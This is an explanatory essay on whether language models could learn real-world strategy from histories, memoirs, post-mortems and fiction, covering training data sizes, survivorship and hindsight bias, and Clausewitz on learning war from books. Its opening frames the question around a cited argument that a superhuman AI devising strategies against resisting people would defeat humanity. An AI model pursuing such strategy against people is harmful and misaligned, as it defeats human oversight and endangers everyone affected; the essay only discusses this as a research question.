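# Can language models learn real-world strategy from the written record of human plans, successes and failures?

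## What is being asked, and why do people disagree?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learned from a large part of the public internet and many books. This text includes histories, memoirs, business case studies, accident reports, war novels and arguments about them. These describe what people wanted, what they tried, what happened and why the writer thinks it happened. The question is whether a model that learns from this record of human plans can form plans for new goals and carry them out in the real world.

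The question became more pressing in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose to a generally superhuman AI as surely as they lose to a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict the exact moves. Their argument depends on an AI that can devise strategies against opponents who will resist. A reader may accept that such an AI would be dangerous and still wonder where it would learn to do this under present methods.

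Skeptics doubt that there is enough data to learn real-world strategy. Neural networks, which underlie all these systems, need a lot of data. Language models can learn from the internet, and a chess program can play itself repeatedly, with checkmate as an easily recognised result. An AI with goals in the wider world seems to have neither resource. Nobody has compiled a massive collection of strategies that worked when people carried them out, and nobody can generate one by simulation, because the simulator would already have to include how the world responds to a plan. Real trials are slow, since running a company on a business plan for three months gives only one result.

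Those who reject the doubt answer that the collection already exists in everything anyone has ever written. It includes plans that worked and plans that failed, often with a detailed explanation of the outcome. On this view, any plan that a person could devise without first running a groundbreaking experiment is already in the record or follows from it. Proponents ask what a crowd of extremely able people could not plan if they had thousands of years to read all of it. Sceptics reply that this assumes the readers are already able, when the dispute is whether language models can learn that ability from the record.

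That rejoinder separates two uses of the written record. A competent strategist can consult it for facts and precedents, and few people doubt that this helps. It is much less clear whether a program that starts with no competence can become a competent strategist by learning from the record.

### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and give the model the beginning of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text already contains the true next token, so no person has to mark the answer. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts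 the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text.

Learning to predict text could teach a model about the world. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a student who interviews a physics professor. The professor thinks in silence, then answers, and the transcript contains only the answer. To reliably predict a new answer, a model would have to work through the physics at least as well as the professor did. Similarly, some understanding of rivers, supplies and frightened soldiers should help a model predict the next paragraph in a history of a military campaign. The argument shows that understanding would improve a model's predictions, but experiments are needed to find out how much a given model understands and how much it relies on shallower patterns.

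After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often demonstrations of a good response. Training on demonstrations is a form of imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions of others without trying actions itself. These demonstrations have become expensive. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Such data is attractive because it can show the work step by step, while the data a developer already has may contain only the finished spreadsheet.

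Reinforcement learning comes next. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which of several answers people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sometimes it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Companies now build practice environments for this kind of training. Forethought cites Mechanize, a startup that builds them from real-world software. At this stage the model learns from the consequences of its own output, whereas earlier it learned only from text that other people wrote.

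### Why current models do not settle the matter

*If Anyone Builds It* notes that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were trained only to predict text. They come closest to models that learned only by reading, but they are old and small, so their weakness as planners is little evidence of what a much larger model trained the same way could do. Developers have put every leading model since then through later stages of training as well.

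If a current model writes an excellent plan for opening a chain of bakeries, it is hard to tell how it learned to do so. It may have learned from thousands of retail case studies in its pretraining text, from demonstrations the developer paid a consultant to write, or from rewarded practice on long, unrelated tasks. A bad plan is just as hard to interpret, because later training can hide what a model learned earlier. ChatGPT might well predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still give a different punchline, because its developers trained it not to swear. Similarly, a model could have learned a ruthless negotiating move from its pretraining text and never propose it.

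People disagree about how much weight the later stages of training deserve. The journalist Kelsey Piper has argued that fine-tuning and human feedback make these systems more than predictors of the next token. Commenters objected that both are additions to a system that still basically works by prediction. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks the emphasis on prediction confuses two levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human brain predicts its next sense data, and nobody concludes that people cannot plan. His argument seems right, but it only rebuts one bad reason for thinking that language models can't learn strategy. It leaves open which skills they learn by predicting text.

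Current models provide somewhat more evidence about learning from text than they first appear to. Forethought judges that what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers only to a fairly limited extent. If so, a model's competence in an unusual area, for which nobody built a practice environment, probably depends more on text than its competence at programming does. Comparing copies of one model saved after each training stage would be a cleaner test, but the copy that had only done pretraining would be hard to assess because it continues documents and does not readily pursue a goal.

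### Strategy, and goals without a rulebook

A strategy here means a course of action toward a goal that commits resources under uncertainty and allows for how the world and other people will respond. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, compares three accounts of strategy by management scholars. Alfred Chandler wrote about achieving a goal, Michael Porter about occupying a valuable position, and Richard Rumelt about resolving a problem. In all three, people choose actions to bring about a future they want. Every strategy therefore rests on beliefs about cause and effect, which the strategist often leaves unstated.

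The essay sorts such reasoning into four levels, extending a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, a firm forecasts what will happen if a trend continues and adjusts its stock or hiring to match. At the second, it predicts what will happen if it takes a familiar action. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, might see that customers with discount coupons buy more and decide to give coupons to everyone. Closer analysis would show that coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, so a narrow campaign is enough. The third level concerns actions the firm has never taken. Apple had successfully designed its own phone chips, and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops. At the highest level, the strategist develops a new account of how things could work, as Sam Walton did when he placed Walmart's stores in a new pattern that solved a supply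 problem.

Evidence is scarcer for higher-level strategic decisions. Sales records can support a forecast, but most of the data that would show whether a new kind of business works do not exist until someone has paid to launch it. A model can be trained on accounts of Walton, but only after his idea is no longer new.

A real-world goal is one whose possible means are not limited by fixed rules. Winning at chess doesn't qualify, because a chess program can only choose among legal moves. Drugging its opponent is never an option, however strong the program becomes. Someone running a company can cut prices, sue a competitor, hire away its engineers, lobby a minister or do nothing for a year, and the competitor can respond in any of these ways or in one no one has thought of.

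Games and business differ as much in scoring as in the range of moves. A game of chess has an undisputed result within hours, while a company's results arrive over years and also reflect luck, the economy and rivals' actions. The company's owners may not agree on what counts as winning. *Can AI Do Strategy?* contrasts this with algorithmic trading, where firms handed decisions to machines fairly quickly once an accepted measure showed that the machines did better. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned from a huge library of human games and from many games against itself, according to *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* on the book's website. Business has something like that library but no good equivalent of the games AlphaGo played against itself.

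### Four disputes in one

People who disagree about whether language models can learn strategy from the written record are often answering different questions, and someone can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

People disagree about whether there are enough examples. A sceptic may count every token in pretraining as one lesson and say a model needs about as many recorded strategies, which one estimate puts at a quadrillion. Others deny that strategy needs its own lesson count, because a model reading about a failed merger draws on what it learned about accounting and vanity elsewhere. Much depends on what is missing. Forethought distinguishes a shortage of quantity, where developers need more of a kind of data they already have, from a shortage of coverage, where the data do not contain the skill at all. Ten thousand more case studies might fix a shortage of quantity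 without helping with a shortage of coverage.

Even a very large record could be misleading. Successful founders write memoirs, while many failed firms leave almost no written record, and authors who know how a plan turned out tend to make the outcome look predictable. A model that learns to predict such accounts learns what people write about plans, which may differ a good deal from what happens to plans. Training on millions of accounts can average out errors that fall in different directions, but if the errors mostly lean one way, more accounts make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

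Even if the examples are plentiful and true, it is doubtful whether reading them teaches anyone to act. During pretraining, a model predicts one token at a time, and each prediction follows from the real text even if the previous prediction was wrong. A planner has to take each step from wherever the previous one left it. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, attributes a version of this worry to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that even a vastly superhuman next-token predictor might not be able to produce long, coherent sequences. For Felipe Csaszar, a contributor to the *Strategy Science* issue, the decisive question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to better results later. Anyone who takes that view will expect much less from written records alone.

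Finally, people disagree about whether a model can go beyond its sources. Teppo Felin, another contributor, holds that it cannot, because AI recombines past patterns while strategy demands causal reasoning about the future. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post on the blog of a machine-learning conference, raises the related concern that language models could have a critical weakness if people are their only source of high-quality data. The usual answer is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record the course of a disease that none of them understands. To predict their notes accurately, a model would need some working theory of the disease.

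*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, also from the book's website, defends this in principle but concedes that the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet". That concession is now out of date in mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, much as it can recognise checkmate in chess, so this success does not carry over directly to running a company.

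### What hangs on the answer

If the written record is enough, strategic ability should grow as developers build larger models on text they already hold, and present methods could produce the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If it is not enough, developers will have to record people at work or let models practise, one field after another. On a pessimistic estimate, doing this for the whole economy would take years or decades. Forethought expects a much shorter delay because it thinks AI systems will themselves invent ways of learning that need no more data than a person does.

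## How many accounts of plans exist, and how many would a model need?

A sceptic argued by analogy with text that if a language model needs about a quadrillion (a million billion) tokens, then a model that produces plans needs about a quadrillion historical cases in which someone tried a plan and got a result. Recorded history probably contains fewer such cases.

The token count is wrong, but correcting it barely changes the argument, which depends much more on the assumption that a model needs one case for every token.

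### How much text models learn from

The sceptic was thinking of Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and took it to be about a petabyte, or a quadrillion bytes. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a token takes up about four bytes of plain text, so a petabyte of text would hold about 250 trillion tokens. The sceptic seems to have counted bytes as tokens.

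Developers who publish a figure report much smaller training sets than that. *Motif 3* (2026) gives about 12.5 trillion tokens for the model of that name, or more than 15 trillion if the same text is split using other developers' methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the largest recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta reported more than 30 trillion for its Llama 4 models, including images and video, and a news report, *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, gives 40 trillion for one of them and 22 trillion for another. A quadrillion tokens is 25 to 80 times the size of these training sets. The leading closed models may have used more, but only rough guesses are public.

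A quadrillion is closer to the amount of text that exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimated several stocks of it as of 2024:

| Stock of text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines miss | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Public text, adjusted for quality and repetition | 300 | 100–1,000 |

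The 300 trillion tokens in the last row, the figure that matters to developers, include repeated passes over the same text. Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without much loss. They then raised the total by up to five times because a model can learn from reading the same text more than once. Without that increase, the central estimate for the indexed web leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct usable tokens, and the largest training sets already hold a good part of that. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

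So the sceptic can replace a quadrillion with 30 trillion and keep the conclusion. Nobody has documented 30 trillion plans either.

### Why a token is not a case

Epoch AI usually measures a training set by the smallest unit that triggers an update to the model, which is a token for a language model and a picture for an image model (Our World in Data, 2025). This convention is a sensible way to compare text models, but it does not mean that a model for a new purpose needs 30 trillion of its own natural unit.

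A language model can write a passable sonnet or contract, though it was trained on far fewer than the trillions of each that the sceptic's rule would require. It learned about rhyme, grammar, love and liability from all over the training set, and needed sonnets only to learn what is peculiar to sonnets.

An account of a plan also contains more than one lesson. On a page about a failed siege, for example, the model might have to predict in turn why the commander attacked before winter, what the defenders did when their wells ran dry, and which ally went home. A 3,000-token account gives 3,000 predictions. Most concern spelling and grammar, but perhaps a few dozen depend on motives, moves and effects, and each of those is a chance for training to correct the model's picture of how people behave under pressure.

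All the predictions in one account of a failed siege concern the same event and the same outcome. If the writer was wrong about why the siege failed, every sentence that depends on that explanation is wrong in the same way. Counting tokens therefore overstates how much independent evidence there is about which plans work. The number of separate events is a better measure of that evidence, though it understates what a model can learn about everything else.

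### Where the accounts are

Histories follow a plan over years and often from more than one side. Memoirs give a participant's reasons, sometimes with the options they turned down. After-action reports, which armies write after an operation, record what a unit intended, what happened and what its members would change. They cover thousands of small operations that no historian will write about. Accident investigators reconstruct decisions minute by minute, and software companies publish similar post-mortems after outages.

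Business schools write cases that give the reader the figures a manager had when making a decision, though some stop before the outcome. Court records from fraud trials and bankruptcies can make public the emails and forecasts that a firm would never have published, and the outcome is usually what led to the proceedings.

The most numerous accounts are probably of everyday plans. People on forums explain how they intend to ask for a raise, get planning permission or save a failing restaurant, and some later report how it went. Fiction adds many more plans, with outcomes that the author chose. Each of these kinds of document has biases, and the biases affect what a model learns more than the number of accounts does.

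How developers feed in the text also matters. A model learns most directly how a plan led to an outcome when both appear in the same stretch of text, but in a memoir they may be 200 pages apart. DeepSeek began training with stretches of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to a million. It also made a particular effort to collect long documents, prioritizing scientific papers and technical reports. Both choices should help a model learn from book-length accounts, although the company made them for other reasons and reports no test of planning.

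Most plans are recorded in text that isn't public, such as emails, chat threads, board minutes, internal spreadsheets and classified files. Villalobos and colleagues left instant messages out of their estimate of usable text because using them would raise legal problems and because they are split across rival companies' platforms. The lack of private messages matters more for strategy than for most subjects, because people use them to argue about a plan before they know how it will turn out. Many other plans were never written down.

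### An illustrative count

Nobody can look up how many of these accounts a given model was trained on. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) notes that developers often keep training data private even when they release a model's weights, the internal numbers it learned in training. Researchers have tried to infer the data from a model's vocabulary, the published list of tokens it can use, because developers build that list from the most common character sequences in a sample of text. This method recovers a rough mixture of sources but is far too coarse to identify accounts of plans. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reports an audit of what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 selected releases. The researchers classed 27 as offering the weights but little of the material behind them, and 14 as giving substantial access to training code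 and to data or information for rebuilding the model.

A training set might contain 10 million accounts of plans and their outcomes, though this is a guess, not a measurement. It assumes that the set has 30 trillion tokens, that 0.1% of them (30 billion) belong to such accounts, and that each account averages 3,000 tokens.

The 0.1% is the least certain number here. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the total could be anywhere from 1 million to 100 million accounts. Someone could improve the estimate at fairly low cost by taking a random sample from an open training set and having people, or a model, mark which documents describe both a plan and its outcome.

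Many accounts describe the same event. Developers remove copies of the same page from training data, but not the hundredth book about Waterloo, because its wording is different. If the average event has ten accounts, 10 million accounts describe 1 million events. Extra accounts of one battle are useful because they differ over motives and mistakes, but they add no new outcome. Coverage must also be uneven, with a few famous wars and companies taking up a large share of the accounts and most small ventures getting a paragraph or nothing.

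The sceptic is right that a quadrillion cases do not exist. Even if the whole web consisted of 3,000-token accounts of plans, there would be only about a trillion of them. But a million events is still a lot by human standards, since someone who read one account every day for fifty years would read only about 18,000.

### How many cases would be enough

The number of accounts a model would need depends on what it has to learn from them. It would not need many to estimate how often a familiar kind of plan succeeds. With 1,000 independent and representative cases and a success rate near one half, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 1.6 percentage points.

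Learning from outcomes alone how circumstances combine would take a very large number of cases. Suppose success depends on twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a rival has cash or whether the founder has done this before. These conditions can combine in about a million ways, so a million events spread over every field of human activity would leave nearly all the combinations for any one kind of venture without a case. Human strategists face the same shortage, but they manage because they understand something about cash and rivals before they look at any cases. The number of cases a model needs therefore depends on how much it has already learned from the other 99.9% of its text, and on how well that knowledge applies to strategy.

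Evidence suggests that models need a great deal of help with each new skill. In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, a gap approaching a factor of a million. Patel also observes that, even after pretraining, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and write marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. They post separate job listings for tidying up Word files and drafting merger documents. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice.

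Patel defends the comparison against the common objection that it is unfair to models because people start with whatever evolution built in and then spend years seeing and touching things. Patel argues that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, too small to store anything like a trained model, and that people born blind or deaf lack much of the sensory data but are no less intelligent. These seem like fairly strong reasons to doubt that people get as much data as models do, but they don't show the minimum number of examples a pretrained model needs. Companies buy expert demonstrations until the product is reliable enough to sell, and a model might do a task tolerably well long before that. Still, if a trained model needs hundreds of experts to learn to write a securities filing, it would be surprising if it learned corporate strategy from a few dozen case studies.

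### Getting more out of the same text

The sceptic who proposed a quadrillion cases also said that steady progress in reaching the same accuracy with less data would count against the estimate, and there has been some progress of this kind.

Making models bigger helps, but only up to a point. Researchers commonly describe a model's prediction penalty, or loss, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

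where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The model's size and the data enter as separate terms. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget the two terms are of similar size. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could roughly double before the loss got worse. With β near 0.28, as in the best-known fit, D could then fall by a factor of about ten. Patel uses this result to argue that scale alone will never bring models to human efficiency. The argument is sound if the formula holds far outside the range where people fitted it, which nobody has checked.

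Changes to the training method bring gains of a similar size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work which found that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit drops off quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) assumes that computing power is unlimited and text is scarce. Its recipe combines repeated passes and larger models with strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples, and with ensembling, which pools the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the recipe's best achievable loss. A single model, eight times smaller than the ensemble and trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. On a collection of mathematical text, the paper's methods were 17.5 times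 as data-efficient as continuing ordinary training.

The mathematical result is the most relevant to strategy, because accounts of plans would also be a small specialised collection. If the gain carried over, a model could learn as much from 10 million accounts as it would from 175 million under ordinary training, but that is very uncertain. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on at most 3 billion tokens of text, a tenth of the 30 billion in the illustrative count. It also found that the best settings can require too many consecutive training steps to be practical. Repeated training on an account of one failed siege may improve a model's understanding of that account, but it can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded or add examples of other sieges.

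### Which documents models draw on when they reason

If a model could only use plans it had already read, the number of recorded cases would set a hard limit on the plans available to it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested whether models solve mathematics problems by retrieving a stored answer or by applying a method learned from many documents.

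The direct way to find out whether a document matters is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. That takes far too much computation, so the researchers estimated the effect with influence functions, a statistical technique. Roughly, they calculated how training on a document changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and whether that change makes a given answer more or less probable. They did this for 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from the pretraining text of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

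The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answers to the reasoning questions, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to carry out the procedure, in a formula or in code, and each had only a small effect on any one answer. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to cover every possible case if the training text demonstrates a good variety of procedures.

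This gives some support to the idea that a model can learn strategy from a few million accounts. A model might learn from many stories how to cut off an opponent's supplies or win over a wavering ally, and apply it in a new situation. But strategy is very different from the problems in the experiment. A slope has one correct formula, while nobody can write one down for winning over an ally, and a general may have succeeded because of the weather rather than his method. The researchers also found only that documents helped across problems of the same type, which is weaker evidence than showing that a lesson from sieges helps with price wars.

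Developers also should not necessarily collect more of the documents that proved influential. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to show it next, and proposes judging attribution methods by whether they lead to better decisions about pretraining. For strategy, the obvious experiment would be to train otherwise identical models on all, a tenth and a hundredth of the accounts of plans, replace the missing accounts with other text, and compare the plans the models make. If the models did about equally well, the size of the record would hardly matter. If planning got much worse with each cut, the sceptic would be right to worry about the number of cases, although the estimate of a quadrillion would still be wrong.

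## What do histories, post-mortems and fiction leave out or get wrong?

The written record is missing failures, and its writers already knew how events ended. Soldiers were arguing about both problems two centuries ago, because officers in peacetime had to learn war largely from books.

### Failures that nobody writes up

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that lasted long enough for someone to record them. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) describes how it affects managers who try to learn from other companies. They can observe only the companies that still exist, and business books and newspapers concentrate on the most successful of those. This makes risky practices look better than they are. A practice that makes results more variable without improving them on average will produce some big successes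 and some ruinous failures, but managers can't observe the companies that it ruined.

Suppose a bold strategy pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 2 otherwise. Its mean payoff is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. A cautious strategy pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 otherwise, for a mean of 0.8. Anyone who saw all the results would choose the cautious strategy. But if people write up only the successes, every account of the bold strategy reports a gain of 10 and every account of the cautious one a gain of 1, so the bold strategy looks ten times better.

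Even when writers record a few failures, the worse strategy can still look better. Suppose 1,000 people try each strategy, and writers record every success but only one failure in ten. The record then contains 100 successes and 90 failures for the bold strategy, with an average payoff of (100 × 10 − 90 × 2) / 190, or about 4.3. For the cautious strategy, it contains 900 successes and 10 failures, with an average payoff of about 0.98. The bold strategy's average payoff still looks more than four times as high. The bold strategy also appears to succeed slightly more than half the time, although it really succeeds only one time in ten.

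A reader who knows the recording rates can correct for this. Each recorded failure represents ten real ones, so counting it ten times recovers the true means.

| What the reader sees | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Successes only | 10 | 1 |
| All successes, one failure in ten | 4.3 | 0.98 |
| The same, counting each failure ten times | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The reader doesn't need exact rates to tell which strategy is better. Someone who thinks writers record one failure in five, when they record one in ten, would estimate about 0.2 for boldness and 0.9 for caution. They would correctly rank caution higher, though they would wrongly conclude that boldness makes money. With no correction at all, caution would look better only if writers recorded more than about a third of the failures. If writers record no failures, the reader has nothing to weight and would need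 a count of everyone who tried, perhaps from a company register, and some idea of how much those who failed lost.

Successes are written about more than failures, and pretraining does not reweight documents to correct for this. A famous success may be the subject of hundreds of documents. The problem is probably worse for business than for war, because the losing side in a war often writes about its defeat too.

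The most successful people are the most likely to have biographers, but their cases may not be the best ones to learn from. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in a simple mathematical model that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues. This can happen when luck occasionally produces enormous results, because those who survive every round may then be extraordinarily lucky and only moderately skilled.

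*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias*, a later paper on how firms learn from one another, notes Denrell's conclusion that people who ignore selection bias will spread risky and unreliable management practices. Language models could add to the problem. If their training data leads them to recommend bold strategies, and people then publicise the ventures that worked, the next training set will favour boldness even more.

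### Outcomes that look inevitable afterwards

Recording more failures would not fix the way people describe them. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell observed that people tend to call management visionary when a decision turns out well and reckless when the same decision turns out badly. They want a firm's results to have definite causes, although those results also depend on many random events that managers can't control.

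Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was, makes this worse. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one, and for most of these students it was false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

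English-speaking students who were not told how a war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among students who were not told the ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, people who were told an outcome rated it as more probable than people who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

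Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new participants to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average difference was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked participants to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome.

The students' beliefs about who won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this as the most relevant fact in the passage, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly unimportant. Historians make the same kind of judgement when they decide what to put in a book. They include the facts that seem to have led to the outcome and leave out many that pointed elsewhere. A model trained on such books could therefore become good at predicting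 how a written account ends but remain poor at judging a situation when no historian has already selected the facts.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's database of replications lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect (0.60 standard deviations), and failures from 2024 and 2025. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in this kind of experiment than on whether hindsight bias exists.

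Hindsight bias doesn't always show up in written text. Wikipedia articles about most events, including elections, don't seem to become more suggestive of the outcome once editors know it, possibly because the site requires reliable sources, but articles about disasters do. People who read a version of the article on the Fukushima nuclear plant from after the 2011 accident found the accident more foreseeable than people who read the version from before it. Post-mortems may have the same bias, since most of them are about disasters.

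### Hidden causes and hidden motives

Even an unbiased sample of plans would show only which strategies went together with success. Suppose generals with larger armies attack more boldly and also win more often. Someone who read about a thousand battles would find that bold generals won more often, even if boldness contributed nothing. This is confounding, in which a hidden common cause, here army size, makes two things vary together.

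The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz warned in *On War* (1832) that events in war seldom have a single cause. A critic has to work out how much each cause contributed, and this is harder for more distant effects. It may be clear why an army lost a battle, but explaining how that battle affected the whole war means allowing for everything else that happened in it.

Clausewitz also doubted that a long list of cases could settle such questions. If someone listed a dozen battles lost by the side that attacked in separate converging columns, an opponent could list a dozen won the same way. He argued that a writer had to trace how the columns contributed to the result in a particular battle, and thought one example analysed that thoroughly would teach more than ten treated superficially. He accepted that the details of individual cases might cancel out across enough cases, but thought writers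 abused this argument.

If he was right, 10 million accounts of plans would be much less useful if most mentioned a plan only in passing. A detailed account can sometimes overcome confounding by naming the common cause. But detailed accounts also disagree. Clausewitz noted that some writers admired the Austrian commander Daun for prudence while others despised him for timidity, and that critics blamed Napoleon's defeat in 1812 on both too much energy and too little. A model trained on all these accounts can learn each view without learning which is right.

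Histories also leave out motives. Clausewitz observed that commanders sometimes conceal their motives on purpose, and that others are so fleeting that history loses them. Whether a document survives depends partly on how secret it was. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, a study of wargames before the First World War, describes how the German General Staff burned most or all copies of its yearly deployment plans once they were out of date. Records of its training exercises survived more often because the army circulated them widely and classified them as less secret.

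Historians then had to decide what the surviving records meant. Terence Zuber used exercises in which German forces counterattacked against a French invasion to argue that Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, had never planned his famous sweep through Belgium into France. Other historians replied that these exercises trained officers and did not rehearse real plans. One exercise in late 1905 put seven-eighths of the German army in the east, unlike the real deployment plans. Schlieffen had tested the sweep in a separate wargame with his most senior staff, for a war against France alone. Its records survived only by chance, in participants' personal papers, so someone who read everything that was easy to find could have come away with the wrong plan.

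Writers can also overlook an option because it has gone out of fashion. In July 1796 Napoleon stopped besieging Mantua so that he could attack the Austrian armies coming to relieve it. He won brilliantly, but he lost his siege guns and the city held out for another six months. Clausewitz thought that Napoleon's 40,000 men could have stayed behind fortified lines around the city, with little to fear from the 50,000 Austrians. Armies had often succeeded with this method under Louis XIV, but by 1796 it was so unfashionable that Clausewitz could find no critic who had considered it. A model trained on those critics' work would probably not suggest the idea unless its training data also covered the older wars and it connected the two.

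### Learning war from books

Clausewitz still thought historical examples were useful. He said a writer can use one to explain an idea, to show how it applies in real circumstances, to prove that something is possible, or to derive a general theory. An invented example can be good enough to explain an idea, and an undoubted fact is enough to prove a possibility, but a general theory requires much more careful analysis.

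This helps to explain why an unreliable record could produce a model that is fluent about strategy but poor at it. A model can learn from even bad histories what a flanking attack is and that one can succeed, but it is much less likely to learn when to try one. Clausewitz also preferred examples from recent wars, because older accounts had lost the small details a commander would need.

Clausewitz was more doubtful about whether anyone could turn reading into skill. He thought theory should educate a future commander's mind but not "accompany him to the field of battle". An architect can apply a formula he has looked up without thinking much about why it works, but a commander faces an opponent who reacts, so he needs the relevant knowledge in his head to make a decision at any moment. Clausewitz remarked that the most distinguished generals had rarely come from the most learned officers.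 He also thought that anyone who wanted to teach war entirely through historical examples would first need long experience of war.

*Znaczenie historii w kształtowaniu się teorii wojny Carla von Clausewitza* (Górka, 2018), a study of the role of history in Clausewitz's thinking, emphasises a more hopeful side. It examines how his historical studies could help soldiers who had never fought develop an intuition for battle in peacetime. The two readings are compatible if books can prepare people to learn quickly from experience. But a person who reads about war already knows what it is like to be tired, afraid or unsure whom to trust.

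The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Written accounts therefore miss some tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced negotiator may notice that the other side is about to give way without being able to say how they noticed. They can describe the feeling in a memoir, but the description won't help a reader to have it at the right moment.

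A language model can learn a skill from text even if nobody has described the skill. Fluent speakers of English can't state most of the rules they follow, yet models learned to write grammatical English from what those speakers wrote. A model might therefore learn more about negotiating from transcripts of negotiations than from negotiators' memoirs.

The reply is strongest for work that people do in writing, and weaker when a decision depends on things nobody wrote down, such as a silence in a meeting or how tired a crew looked. Clausewitz said that one had to see Napoleon's veterans stand firm under heavy cannon fire to understand what such troops could do. Modern managers do more of their work in writing than his generals did, but most of their messages are private.

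### Post-mortems and documents from before the outcome

Post-mortems partly correct survivorship bias because organisations usually write them after failures, but as a result they leave out most successes. If 80% of reports on software outages mention a rushed release, a reader can't conclude much about rushed releases without knowing how many caused no trouble, and organisations rarely write reports about those.

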